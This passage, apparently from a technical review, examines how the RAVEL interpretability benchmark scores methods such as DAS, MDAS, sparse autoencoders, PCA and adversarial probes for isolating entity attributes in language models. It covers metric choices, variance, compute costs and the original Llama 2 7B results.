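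The score also depends on when the averaging happens. For DAS on unseen verbs, the average Iso and Cause scores are nearly equal, at 51.3% and 52.3%, but none of the four verb features is balanced. The feature for a verb's definition scores 90.3% and 12.0%, and the feature for its past tense scores 11.9% and 92.0%. The harmonic mean of the two averages is 51.8%, while the average of the four features' harmonic means is only 24.4%. A benchmark that penalizes one-sided features therefore has to apply the penalty to each attribute before averaging.

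Finally, the Iso score does not show which attribute changed or what it changed to. A change from "French" to "Japanese" and a change from "French" to nonsense each count as one failure, though the first means that the feature also encodes language and the second means that the edit broke something. To distinguish the two, Huang and colleagues also plot a grid with a Cause score for every combination of feature and attribute. A value of 0.62 in the cell for the continent feature and the timezone question means that swapping the continent feature changed the answer to the source city's timezone 62% of the time.

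### Other ways to summarize the scores

The simplest remedy is to report the Cause and Iso scores for every attribute and leave out the average. Readers can then spot an idle feature immediately, but they often can't rank two methods, because one has the better Cause score and the other the better Iso score.

Part of that difference comes from the size of the features, so Huang and colleagues plot both scores for features that take up from about 1% to about 50% of the available coordinates. Larger features generally have higher Cause and lower Iso, so each method moves from the corner where nothing is replaced (Cause 0, Iso 1) towards the corner where everything is replaced (Cause 1, Iso 0). The straight line between these corners represents the coin-flipping strategy, and the plain average of the two scores measures how far above this line a method gets. MDAS gets well above it with features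 that use about 4% of the coordinates. The plot favours methods that separate attributes with small features, though 1% of the coordinates is about 41 directions for a subspace of Llama 2 7B's vector and about 164 units for the sparse autoencoder.

The harmonic mean and the minimum both give zero to a method that does nothing, which is their main advantage. The minimum is the harsher of the two, since raising the higher score doesn't change it. But both measures reward balanced scores even when a method separates nothing. The coin-flipping strategy has a Cause of 0.5 and an Iso of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 on either measure, well above the zero for doing nothing. The adversarial probe's scores for cities, 51.6 and 46.2, are close to this. Ranking the probe slightly below the sparse autoencoder, as the plain average does, was therefore not wrong, and the sensible conclusion is that neither method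 separates the attributes of cities well.

Another option is to rescale the scores. If b is the do-nothing baseline and t is the score of a strongly supervised method, a "skyline" that estimates what is attainable, then the rescaled version of a score s is

(s − b) / (t − b)

so that 0 means no better than doing nothing and 1 means as good as the skyline. Chaudhary and Geiger use DAS as their skyline. The next table applies the formula to scores that Muratore and Mathis list for Gemma 2 2B, with their random subspace standing in for the do-nothing baseline. All the scores are averages over layers, in percent, and the last column is again new arithmetic.

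| Attribute | Random subspace | Masking of neurons | DAS | Masking, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 61 | 66 | 75 | 0.36 |
| Country | 50 | 53 | 57 | 0.43 |
| Language | 55 | 54 | 62 | −0.14 |

Masking's raw score is highest for continent, but relative to what is attainable, it does at least as well for country. For language, it does slightly worse than a random subspace, even though its raw score is 54%.

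Rescaling makes attributes with different numbers of values comparable, but it also magnifies small errors. The scores for the country span only seven points and are rounded to whole numbers, so the 0.43 could be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.6. A method can also score above the skyline. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Muratore and Mathis's method averages 95% and DAS averages 88% in the same model, so the method's rescaled score would be above 1.

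A fair report would probably give Cause and Iso scores for each attribute, with one row for an unedited run and another for full replacement. If a single number is necessary, the plain average is acceptable as long as the baseline is shown next to it.

### Matching tokens or measuring probabilities

RAVEL scores an edit only by the model's most likely token, so a near miss counts as a complete failure. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "Japan" from 1% to 45% and lowers that of "France" from 90% to 50%. This edit has a large effect but adds nothing to the Cause score. A slightly stronger edit that put "Japan" ahead would count as a full success.

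An alternative is to check which answer on a fixed list the model prefers, ignoring any other output. Muratore and Mathis tried both rules on the carry in two-digit addition, where the list holds two sums, one with the carry and one without. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, their method succeeds in 46.3% of cases if the model has to write the expected number and in 71.3% if it only has to prefer that number to the other sum. They conclude that the carry moves, but that the model often then writes a number that is not on the list. The more lenient rule also has a higher chance baseline, because guessing between two sums is right half the time.

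The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. In a related experiment, Muratore and Mathis trained edits that push the model towards a requested sum without a source prompt. One version was trained only to make the requested sum the more likely of the two listed sums. It succeeds in 93.2% of cases under the lenient rule and 63.7% when the model writes freely. The other version was also trained to keep the model's probability on those two sums, and it succeeds in 77.3% and 75.0% of cases, respectively. The lenient rule might suit someone who wants to know where the model stores the carry, but someone who wants the model to give a particular answer needs to score what it writes freely.

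A finer measure compares all the probabilities on the list. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. On the science questions, Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on the model's own probabilities and another on the correct answers. After a swap, the first brings the model to a KL divergence of 0.020 from its answers to the source question, against 0.090 for the second. On the exact-match score of Mueller and colleagues, the second is slightly ahead, with 71.45% against 70.03%. (The two measures use different test pairs, so part of the reversal could come from that.)

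KL divergence also penalizes overconfidence. When Muratore and Mathis adjust for how sharp the probabilities are, the second subspace's score improves from 0.090 to 0.058 and the first's barely changes. Much of the original gap therefore came from differences in the model's confidence rather than in which answer it favoured.

For RAVEL, a measure of this kind needs target probabilities, which are hard to get. Knowing that Tokyo is in Asia doesn't determine how probable "Asia" should be after a perfect swap. Muratore and Mathis take the target from the model itself by asking it about the source city. Their list mixes countries, continents and languages, and when they ask for a continent, the correct one ranks first on only 43.8% of the prompts. They suggest that this is why their method does worse than DAS on RAVEL.

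Exact match can't measure the effect of some interventions. Mueller and colleagues include a task with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One variable is which name appears twice. Changing it alone doesn't change the right answer, so a model with no edit scores 100%. The benchmark therefore uses the *logit difference*, which is the model's raw score for one name minus its raw score for the other, and compares it with the value a simple formula predicts. For this variable, the squared error is 5.39 with no edit, 3.69 with a random subspace and between 2.08 and 3.26 for trained methods.

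Logit differences can detect effects that don't change the answer, but they require a numerical prediction, which RAVEL's facts don't supply. They also make the choice of baseline more important. For the other variable in the same task, the position of the repeated name, the error is 16.19 with no edit and 5.87 with a random subspace. A method with an error of 2.2 looks like a much larger improvement over the first baseline than over the second.

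### Repeated runs and error bars

Huang and colleagues tuned each method on the development data and reported a single run on the test data, without error bars. This makes small differences, such as the 0.3 points between DAS and MDBM on cities, hard to interpret.

The number of test pairs makes the scores look more precise than they are. There are about 4,000 pairs for unseen physical objects. If they were independent, the standard error of a score near 50% would be about 0.8 points. But the pairs reuse only about 100 objects, a quarter of the 400 that remain after filtering. If success depended entirely on the object, the standard error would be about 5 points. The actual standard error is presumably between these two values, and resampling whole objects instead of single pairs would be a good way to estimate it.

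Scores also vary between training runs, because most of these methods start from random numbers. Muratore and Mathis repeated one experiment three times and found a spread of 0.9 points, about the same as the effect of a single test pair in that task. In another of their experiments, with a smaller model, the spread over three runs was almost 3 points, so the spread in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another. Most of their benchmark scores, and most of those from Mueller and colleagues, come from single runs.

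The choice of layer can also inflate the results. Huang and colleagues write in their main text that they tested every layer and report the highest score on the test data. The highest of 32 noisy scores tends to be too high, especially for methods whose results vary a lot. The paper's appendix describes a safer procedure, in which they used layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else, and chose all other settings on the development data.

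Rerunning another group's method can reveal more variation in its score than changing the random seed. Muratore and Mathis reran DAS on the task with the repeated names and got an error of 2.93, compared with the published 2.08. The other trained methods have published errors of 2.33 and 2.35 on that variable, so replacing only the DAS figure would move DAS from first to last among the trained methods.

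## Fitting different methods into one test

Principal component analysis summarizes how data points spread out, a probe predicts labels from vectors, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites vectors as lists of active units. None of these methods was designed to change which continent a model assigns to a city. To score them on RAVEL, an experimenter has to get three things from each: a location in the model, a featurizer for the vector at that location, and a feature. The swap and the scoring are then the same for every method.

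Huang and colleagues use the same kind of location throughout (the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name), so their methods differ only in the featurizer and the feature.

| Method | Featurizer | Feature | Labels the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components (PCA) | Rotation to the directions of greatest spread | Components that a probe gives weight to | Attribute values, for the probe |
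| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Network with more units than the vector has neurons | Units that a probe gives weight to | Attribute values, for the probe |
| Adversarial probe (RLAP) | Rotation that puts the probe's subspace first | That subspace | Attribute values |
| Binary masking (DBM) | None; the coordinates are the neurons | Neurons that a learned mask selects | The right answer after a swap, for the target attribute |
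| DAS | Learned rotation | The first k rotated coordinates | As for DBM |
| MDBM and MDAS | As for DBM and DAS | As for DBM and DAS | The right answer after a swap, for every attribute |

Huang and colleagues list the supervision of PCA and the SAE as "None". Both featurizers are learned without supervision, but choosing a feature from them still requires attribute labels.

### Principal components

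PCA finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on until there are as many directions as neurons. These directions form an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without losing information. Huang and colleagues first rescale each neuron to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training data, and undo the rescaling when they map the edited vector back.

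This procedure does not involve continents, so to find the components that carry the continent, Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict it from all the components. They add an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The feature consists of the components whose weight is above a small threshold. They try four penalty strengths, and a weaker penalty gives a feature that includes more components.

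At every strength, the selected components overlapped heavily with the first few principal components. The penalty may be partly responsible. A component that varies little needs a large weight to affect the prediction, and the penalty discourages large weights. The classifier may therefore select a component that varies widely even if one that varies less encodes the continent more cleanly.

### Sparse autoencoders

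An SAE has an encoder, which turns the hidden vector h into a longer list of unit activations f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation ĥ of the vector:

f = ReLU( W₁(h − b₂) + b₁ )

ĥ = W₂ f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so many units can be inactive. Training minimizes the distance between h and its copy ĥ, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty favours using few units, in the hope that each unit will stand for one recognizable concept.

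Huang and colleagues' SAE expands 4,096 neurons to 16,384 units. They trained it on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, each mentioning an entity from the training set. This is less text than people normally use for SAEs, and much narrower. *SAEBench*, for example, trains its SAEs on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The units have no labels, so Huang and colleagues use an L1 probe to choose the feature, as they do for PCA.

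### The adversarial probe

A probe normally tries to read an attribute off a vector. The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) looks for the part of the vector that the probe needs by trying to remove it. Let W be a matrix with k orthonormal rows, meaning that each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Then (I − WᵀW)h is the vector h without its component in the subspace that the rows span. A linear classifier θ learns to predict the attribute from what is left, while the training adjusts W to make the classifier fail:

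min over θ, max over W, of Σ CE( θᵀ(I − WᵀW)h, A(E) )

CE is the cross-entropy, which for one example is the negative log of the probability given to the right answer. When the classifier can no longer do well, the removed subspace should contain the information it relied on. That subspace is the feature, and the featurizer is a rotation that maps the subspace to the first k coordinates.

Erasure can easily remove too much. If the target is the continent, for example, a classifier can predict it from information about the country in the vector, so W has to remove that part of the country information as well. The method also uses only vectors and labels and never runs the language model on an edited vector, so it can select information that a classifier can detect but the model does not use.

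For attributes with many possible values, such as numeric ones, Huang and colleagues have the classifier predict only the first token of the answer. For a longitude, that may be just the first digit.

### Learning which neurons to swap

Differential binary masking (DBM) learns from the swaps themselves. Each neuron i gets a trainable number mᵢ, and the edited vector is a blend of the base and source vectors:

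h_new = (1 − σ(m/T)) ∘ h_base + σ(m/T) ∘ h_source

The symbol ∘ means multiplication neuron by neuron. σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and T is a "temperature" that falls during training. At first the mask mixes the two vectors, so training can adjust it smoothly. As T falls, the mask approaches a yes-or-no choice for each neuron. Chaudhary and Geiger lower T from 10 to 0.1. A neuron with m = 0.5 starts at σ(0.05) = 0.51, about half Paris and half Tokyo, and ends at σ(5) = 0.99, almost entirely Tokyo.

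The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output after the swap and the source entity's value, plus a penalty λ‖m‖₁ meant to keep the mask small. As written, this penalty pulls m towards 0, where the sigmoid is one half rather than 0, so the code presumably penalizes σ(m/T) instead. The language model's weights stay fixed. The feature is the set of neurons whose mask values end up close to 1.

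DBM can only choose among the coordinates it receives. If every neuron mixes continent and language, no mask over neurons will separate them.

### Learning a subspace to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the coordinates too. In its original form, it trains a full n × n rotation and swaps the first k rotated coordinates. Training n orthogonal vectors is expensive, and the swap only needs the k that form the feature, so Huang and colleagues learn just those, as the rows of a matrix W. The edited vector is

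h_new = (I − WᵀW) h_base + WᵀW h_source

The first term is the base vector without its part in the subspace, and the second is the source vector's part in the subspace. W starts out random. After each swap, the loss is CE(II(M, F, x, x′), A(E′)), which is low if the model gives a high probability to the source entity's value. Gradient descent then rotates the rows of W to lower the loss.

An example with two neurons shows what the formula does. Let the vector for Paris be (5, 0) and the one for Tokyo (4, 7), and let W have the single row (0.6, 0.8). Its length is 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The matrix WᵀW has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), which gives

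(I − WᵀW) h_base = (3.2, −2.4)

WᵀW h_source = (4.8, 6.4)

h_new = (8, 4)

Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), Paris is at 3, while Tokyo and the edited vector are both at 8. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), Paris and the edited vector are both at −4, while Tokyo is at 1. The swap has copied Tokyo's coordinate along the first direction and kept Paris's along the second. The first neuron is now 8, although it was 5 for Paris and 4 for Tokyo. Copying a single neuron could only have produced (4, 0) or (5, 7).

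Suppose the rest of the toy model outputs "Asia" if the coordinate along (0.6, 0.8) is above 5, and "Japanese" if the coordinate along (−0.8, 0.6) is above 0. The edited vector (8, 4) then gives "Asia" and "French", as it should. If W were (0, 1) instead, the swap would copy the second neuron and produce (5, 7), whose coordinates in the two directions are 8.6 and 0.2. The model would then output "Asia", but also "Japanese" instead of "French".

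The DAS loss does not penalize this, because it depends only on the continent. If the probability of "Asia" rises with the first of these coordinates, the loss for this pair is even slightly lower for the neuron, where that coordinate is 8.6, than for the clean direction, where it is 8. Other pairs of cities might correct this, but only if continent and language vary independently enough in the training data.

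### Training on the other attributes as well

MDAS, the multi-task form of DAS that Huang and colleagues introduce, adds the missing requirement to the loss:

Loss = CE( II(M, F, x, x′), A(E′) ) + average over A* ≠ A of CE( II(M, F, x*, x′), A*(E) )

The first term is the Cause term, for a base prompt x about the target attribute. The rest is the average of the Iso terms, one for each other attribute A*, with a base prompt x* about that attribute. In the toy model, W = (0, 1) now has a high loss on the language question, and training turns it towards (0.6, 0.8). MDBM adds the same terms to the loss for the mask. Huang and colleagues found that MDBM usually works better without the size penalty, since the Iso terms already discourage swapping unnecessary neurons.

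This loss has the same structure as the Disentangle score, apart from a factor of two, but uses log probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. This changes how much a method gains from a one-sided feature. Suppose that without any edit the model gives "Asia" a probability of 0.0001 and is almost certain of "French". The Cause term is then about 9.2 and the Iso term about 0. An edit that left the base and source answers at 50% each on both questions would have a total loss of only 1.4. The Disentangle score would be about 0.5 in both cases. Training with this loss therefore pushes MDAS strongly away from features that do nothing, at least on its training data.

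Other papers train DAS on mixed questions without calling it multi-task, so the method they call DAS is closer to MDAS than to DAS as Huang and colleagues use the names. Chaudhary and Geiger's training data for the country feature includes questions about the continent, with the base city's continent as the right answer. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the loss compares the model's output with what a hypothesis predicts, and the hypothesis predicts no change for questions about other attributes.

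### When the featurizer damages the vector

An experimenter can undo a rotation exactly, apart from rounding error, but passing a vector through an SAE can change the model's answers even when no features are swapped. Chaudhary and Geiger measured this damage in GPT-2 small, which has layers numbered 0 to 11. They replaced the vector at the city's name with the SAE's reconstruction and counted how many countries the model still got right. The table shows some of their results for three SAEs, made by OpenAI, Joseph Bloom and Apollo Research. The Apollo SAE was trained partly to preserve the model's outputs and later activations.

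| SAE and layer | Mean squared error | Countries still right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, layer 1 | 152 | 95% |
| Bloom, layer 1 | 551 | 56% |
| Apollo, layer 1 | 2,130 | 1% |
| Bloom, layer 5 | 937 | 77% |
| Apollo, layer 5 | 2,354 | 83% |
| Bloom, layer 11 | 846,887 | 100% |

In layer 1, the damage increases with the error, but in layer 5, the Apollo SAE preserves more of the countries than the Bloom SAE despite having more than twice the error. The damage depends on whether the error falls on information the model uses, which the squared error doesn't measure. The last row is an extreme case because no layer comes after layer 11 to carry information from the city's name to the end of the prompt, so even an enormous error there can't affect the answer.

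One remedy is to add the error back. Let f_base be the SAE's activations for the base vector and f_new the same activations after the swap. The error is e = h_base − (W₂ f_base + b₂), and adding it to the decoded vector gives

h_new = W₂ f_new + b₂ + e = h_base + W₂ (f_new − f_base)

When the SAE's reconstruction error is added back, the edit consists only of the changes to the swapped units, so an empty swap leaves the vector unchanged. Mueller and colleagues add the error back in all their SAE interventions. *SAEBench* adds it back in some of its other tests but omits it on RAVEL, because including it lowered the Cause score and often reduced the Disentangle score by about 0.02.

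A small calculation suggests why repairing the damage by adding the SAE's error back lowers the score. Let one direction represent the country, at +10 for Paris and −10 for Tokyo, and another the language, at +10 for Paris. Suppose the SAE reproduces every value at 80% of its size. Swapping in Tokyo's country value without adding the error gives −8 for the country and +8 for the language. The error for Paris is +2 in both directions, so adding it gives −6 and +10. This fully restores the language but moves the country back towards France, because the error contains information about Paris that the swap can't change.

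Both choices are defensible. With the error added back, the test measures what the SAE's units do when everything else stays in place. Without it, the test measures how well the SAE can replace the vector, so any knowledge the SAE loses lowers its score. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, and a gap of 0.02 is large enough to reorder SAEs with close scores.

### Choosing units after the fact

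PCA and SAEs produce thousands of coordinates but don't identify which ones encode the continent. The benchmark therefore also scores the method used to choose them, so two experimenters can get different results from the same SAE.

Huang and colleagues' L1 probe selects units that predict the attribute, but a swap needs all the units through which the attribute affects the answer. If two units encode the country, the probe can predict it from one of them, and the L1 penalty pushes the weight on the other toward zero. A swap would then change the selected unit to Japan and leave the other at France. The probe can also select a unit that correlates with the country but has no effect on the answer.

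A learned mask avoids both problems because it is trained on the model's output after the swap. Chaudhary and Geiger trained masks over SAE units in this way, and *SAEBench* follows their approach instead of Huang and colleagues'. It trains an MDBM mask for each attribute on 7,000 examples. Half of them test whether the target changes, and half test whether the other attributes stay the same. A low score in *SAEBench* is therefore more likely to reflect the SAE's units than a low score in Huang and colleagues' comparison, which could come from the probe.

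The mask also makes featurizers easier to compare. Mueller and colleagues use the same masking procedure for neurons, principal components and SAE units, and Chaudhary and Geiger do the same for neurons and SAE units. Because the data and training objective are held constant, most of the difference in score should come from the coordinates. The comparison is still not perfectly even, since an SAE, for example, gives the mask several times as many coordinates to choose from but is the only featurizer with a reconstruction error.

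But with a mask, the SAE is no longer unsupervised in any strong sense. Although it learns its units from unlabelled text, the mask that selects the feature is trained on thousands of examples of the same kind of swap that the test scores.

### Size, place, tuning and data

Feature size is hard to compare because the featurizers have different numbers of coordinates. In layer 1 of GPT-2 small, Chaudhary and Geiger's DAS feature for the country takes up 76% of the rotated coordinates, while the feature from OpenAI's SAE takes up 1.5% of the units. But 97.7% of the SAE's units are inactive for these prompts. The mask swaps about 70% of the active units, which are the ones that matter for a swap, so the two features are about equally large.

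The training covered only two attributes, so a coordinate that affects neither of them could end up in the feature without increasing the loss. The 76% therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 needs most of the vector to store a country. Someone who wants the smallest sufficient feature has to penalize size or try several sizes. For the adversarial probe, DAS and MDAS, Huang and colleagues try 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions and keep the number with the best Disentangle score on the development data. The probe does best with 32 or 128 for attributes that a linear classifier predicts well, while DAS and MDAS do best with 512 or 2,048 for most attributes, so using the same size for all three would have put at least one at a disadvantage.

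The layer also has to suit the methods, and using the same layer for all of them can favour one. Huang and colleagues use layer 16 for cities, which is also where MDAS's country feature scored highest. If they chose the layer for that reason, the other methods were tested where MDAS was strongest. Choosing a layer for each method on development data avoids this, but it isn't always possible, because SAEs exist only for the layers they were trained on. The Apollo SAEs for GPT-2 small, for instance, cover three of its twelve layers.

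Mueller and colleagues report each method's score at its best layer and its average score over all layers. At each layer, they test the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and keep the better result. The average favors methods that work at many layers, including layers where the information may already have moved elsewhere. The best layer is closer to what a practitioner would use.

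Training budgets raise a similar problem. *SAEBench* trains its masks for 2 epochs (passes over the data) but trains its supervised reference method, a combination of MDAS and MDBM, for 10 because it has more parameters to learn. Giving both 2 epochs would have matched the budget but might have left the larger method undertrained. Training each method until it stops improving is probably fairer, provided the experimenter applies that rule to all of them. *SAEBench* judged the reference method's convergence by manual inspection and doesn't report the same check for the masks.

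Mueller and colleagues did not tune any method exhaustively. For RAVEL, they made the DAS subspace an eighth the size of the residual stream, based on Huang and colleagues' experiments with an older model, and trained for one epoch on about 30,000 examples. They used the same learning rate for both models, but batches of 128 examples for Llama 3.1 8B and 32 for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma's features therefore got about 940 updates and Llama's about 235, which makes it harder to attribute differences in the results to the models themselves.

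Even the amount of training data depends on whether one counts entities or pairs. With the entity split, a probe gets 400 labelled cities. DAS can pair each city with any other, which makes about 160,000 pairs before counting the different prompts. Swap-based methods get many more distinct examples from the same facts, so a report should give both the number of labelled entities and the number of pairs.

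### What the methods cost

Huang and colleagues ran everything on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, and give these approximate times for Llama 2 7B:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| SAE: one pass over 100,000 stored vectors | 100 seconds |
| Adversarial probe: 100 iterations, 128 directions | 1 hour |
| DBM or MDBM: training on 1,000 pairs | 35 seconds |
| DAS or MDAS: training on 1,000 pairs, 128 directions | 50 seconds |
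| Testing on 1,000 pairs | 20 seconds |

The SAE is fast because it trains on vectors that Huang and colleagues extracted beforehand, while masking and DAS have to run Llama on every pair and then pass the error back through it. Training time for DAS and the adversarial probe also depends heavily on the number of directions, because training has to keep them perpendicular.

RAVEL has 23 attributes, and DAS needs a separate feature for each, so a full search over 32 layers and four subspace sizes would take 2,944 training runs. At 50 seconds each, the runs would take about 41 hours for every thousand training pairs, and larger subspaces would take longer. This training time is a practical reason for fixing the layer in advance.

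An SAE needs only one training run per layer and can then be used for any number of attributes, but choosing its units with a mask adds some compute for each attribute. In *SAEBench*, the RAVEL test takes about 45 minutes per SAE on a smaller GPU, plus 45 minutes of preparation, and is the slowest of the suite's eight tests. Chaudhary and Geiger needed about an hour for each mask and 36 hours for the whole study, even though they used GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards.

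### Should supervised methods be in the ranking?

MDAS is trained on a smooth version of the benchmark's score. An SAE is trained without using the attributes and has to represent everything in the text with one fixed set of units. Researchers disagree about what it means when MDAS scores higher.

Chaudhary and Geiger treat the supervised method as a skyline, as do Mueller and colleagues, who find it unsurprising that DAS wins when it is the only method that learns its features with supervision. On this view, ranking supervised and unsupervised methods together mostly shows that labels help. The methods also have different purposes. DAS can find the continent only because someone already had a list of continents. An SAE might find a concept that nobody had thought to look for, but this would not raise its RAVEL score.

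A skyline is still useful for judging SAEs. Chaudhary and Geiger point out that if DAS finds separate linear subspaces for country and continent, an SAE whose units spanned those subspaces could do equally well.

Huang and colleagues instead put all the methods in one table, with a column for the type of supervision. Someone who has labels and wants to locate an attribute has no reason to prefer a method that doesn't use them, and the test entities or templates are new to every method. The boundary between supervised and unsupervised methods is also blurred, because Huang and colleagues use the Disentangle score on development data to choose the feature size for every method, including PCA and the SAE, and an SAE with a learned mask trains on the same kind of examples as MDAS.

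Training on the scored quantity doesn't guarantee a good score either. MDBM has the same Cause and Iso terms as MDAS but can only select neurons, so if MDAS does better, its learned directions must be helping. They could help because they match the model's own structure or because they give the training more freedom. A method can also beat a skyline, as Muratore and Mathis's method beat DAS on the science questions.

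Much of the disagreement goes away once the question is specific. The joint ranking is right for someone choosing a tool to locate a known attribute, with the labels and computing time listed next to the scores. MDAS is irrelevant to whether SAEs provide better units of analysis than neurons, which is better tested by comparing a mask over SAE units with the same mask over neurons. Chaudhary and Geiger, and Mueller and colleagues, both ran that comparison and found no general advantage for the SAEs. This is stronger evidence against SAEs as featurizers for known attributes than the gap between their scores and those of DAS, because the neurons had no more supervision than the SAE units.

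## The first comparison, on Llama 2 7B

Huang and colleagues published RAVEL in 2024 with a comparison of seven methods and one baseline, which replaces the entire vector. They ran the comparison on Llama 2 7B, which Meta had released in 2023. The model is old now, and the results matter mainly as the starting point for later comparisons. All eight conditions edit the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. The results are Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over the five entity types.

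| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-vector replacement | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Given Llama 2's accuracy on the filtered prompts, an unedited run would score about 47.7. PCA and whole-vector replacement score well below that. On unseen entities, the sparse autoencoder and the adversarial probe score about one point above it, a difference too small to mean much in a single run. The methods that train on swaps do better, but even MDAS closes only about a quarter of the gap between 47.7 and 100 on unseen entities, and about a third on unseen templates.

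Whole-vector replacement also scores below its ideal of 50. The baseline makes the same swap for every target attribute, so its Cause and Iso scores cover the same kinds of question. Together they come to only 81%, so the model gave neither entity's value in roughly a fifth of the tests, possibly because the earlier tokens of the name still belong to the base entity.

Huang and colleagues conclude that more supervision brings better results, but the table supports this only loosely. The adversarial probe learns its featurizer from attribute labels and the autoencoder doesn't, yet their scores on unseen entities differ by 0.2 points. DAS also beats MDBM, even though MDBM has additional training on other attributes. The choice of coordinates matters too. For every entity type on both splits, the directions that MDAS learns score 2.4 to 14.5 points higher than the neurons that MDBM selects under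 the same loss. This result, probably the firmest in the comparison, supports Huang and colleagues' claim that interpretability methods need to look beyond individual neurons.

### From DAS to MDAS

On unseen entities, most of MDAS's advantage over DAS comes from cities, where Iso rises from 51.3% to 89.8% while Cause falls from 73.0% to 57.1%.

The country feature is the clearest example. The DAS version produces the source city's country in 83.8% of tests, but the other five attributes stay the same only 30.1% of the time, so it is not far from a feature for the city as a whole. MDAS raises the 30.1% to 82.7% and lowers the 83.8% to 65.6%. Some of the directions that helped to change the country probably changed other attributes as well, and the Iso terms in the loss discourage using them. (The combined objective may also just be harder to train.)

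| Entity type | DAS, unseen entities | MDAS, unseen entities | DAS, unseen templates | MDAS, unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 62.1 | 73.4 | 58.0 | 70.6 |
| Nobel laureate | 55.5 | 60.8 | 46.5 | 69.2 |
| Verb | 51.8 | 49.5 | 53.9 | 53.8 |
| Physical object | 61.1 | 60.9 | 71.5 | 73.4 |
| Occupation | 51.8 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 60.9 |

Without cities, the average gain on unseen entities would be 1.75 points instead of 3.6. Verbs and physical objects show no gain. On unseen templates, the average gain is 8.3 points, more than half of it from laureates.

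On unseen entities, MDAS's overall score combines an Iso of 87.8% with a Cause of only 32.5%. The best method in the comparison thus changed the target attribute about a third of the time, less often than DAS (47.7%). When the entities are familiar and only the templates are new, MDAS's Cause rises to 48.2% and its Iso drops to 83.0%, so its higher overall score on that split comes entirely from changing the target more often.

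### Which attributes stay together

For cities, Huang and colleagues also measured how often each feature changed the answer to each of the six questions. All five supervised methods (the adversarial probe, DBM, DAS, MDBM and MDAS) had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. A DAS feature for one attribute in either pair also affected the other, and Huang and colleagues found that even MDAS couldn't isolate them. Language and continent, however, could be separated.

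The Iso scores put an upper limit on how entangled two attributes can be. The MDAS feature for longitude has an Iso score of 93.1% on unseen entities, averaged over the five other attributes. Even if every failure fell on latitude, latitude would change in at most 5 × 6.9 = 34.5% of the tests. But the feature's Cause score is only 46.0%, so latitude could be changing three quarters as often as longitude. For the country feature, the same calculation allows the language to change in up to 86.5% of the tests.

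Huang and colleagues write that MDAS has small Cause scores for every combination of a feature with another attribute's question, but also that it fails on these two pairs. These statements are hard to reconcile, though both can be true if "small" means small compared with DAS.

Something similar happens with continent. The paper's appendix reports that most attributes are entangled with continent under all the methods, so the separation of language from continent presumably refers to MDAS or to a difference of degree. It also reports entanglement with timezone and notes that most timezone answers begin with a continent's name, as in Asia/Shanghai. If the score depends on the first token, a timezone question is almost a continent question. A method could then fail to separate the two because of how people write timezones, regardless of the model's vectors.

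### Layers and feature sizes

Huang and colleagues evaluated MDAS features for country across the layers. In the early layers, the features didn't generalize to unseen cities, so Cause was low. Cause was fairly high from layer 8 on, and Iso rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. The Disentangle score peaked at layer 16. They conclude that the model gradually separates a city's attributes as it processes the name.

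Iso can also rise because later tokens have already copied the relevant information from the city's vector. That can't fully explain the result at layer 16, where the country feature still changes the country in 65.6% of tests on unseen cities. But the layer-by-layer finding covers only one attribute and one method, so it may not hold for birth years or verb forms.

The appendix says that Huang and colleagues used layer 7 for everything except cities, while the main text suggests that they searched all 32 layers. If the appendix is right, the other entity types were at a disadvantage, because layer 7 comes just before the layer where the country feature began to work on unseen cities. The results for a laureate's country of birth are consistent with this. MDAS changes the country the model gives in 72.8% of tests with familiar laureates and new templates, but in only 28.0% with new laureates.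 Swapping PCA's features, which contain much of the variation between the vectors, changes it in 70.0% of tests with new laureates. So the vector at layer 7 affects the model's answer for people outside the training set, but the subspace that MDAS learned captures this effect mostly for people inside it.

The main text and appendix also differ on feature size. The main text highlights MDAS features that use about 4% of the dimensions, but the appendix lists 12.5% or 50% (512 or 2,048 out of 4,096) as the best size for most attributes. Both can be true if small features do nearly as well as large ones, but in that case the 4% figure doesn't describe most of the features behind the final scores.

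Three subspaces of 2,048 dimensions are also too large to all be at right angles to one another in a space of 4,096. MDAS learns each attribute's feature in its own training run, and the loss doesn't stop two features from sharing directions. A high score shows that one attribute can change while the others stay the same, which is possible even when their features overlap.

### Does a failed search mean the model is entangled?

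Huang and colleagues suggest that a failure to separate two attributes is evidence that they might not be separable, and that this evidence offers insight into how the model's knowledge is structured. They call the side effects for the difficult pairs "seemingly unavoidable". This cautious wording is appropriate because drawing conclusions about the model from the scores requires several assumptions.

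One assumption is that the methods would have found a clean separation if there had been one. The same pairs were difficult for all five methods, which is evidence for this. The methods find their features in quite different ways, so a quirk of one loss function is unlikely to explain the agreement.

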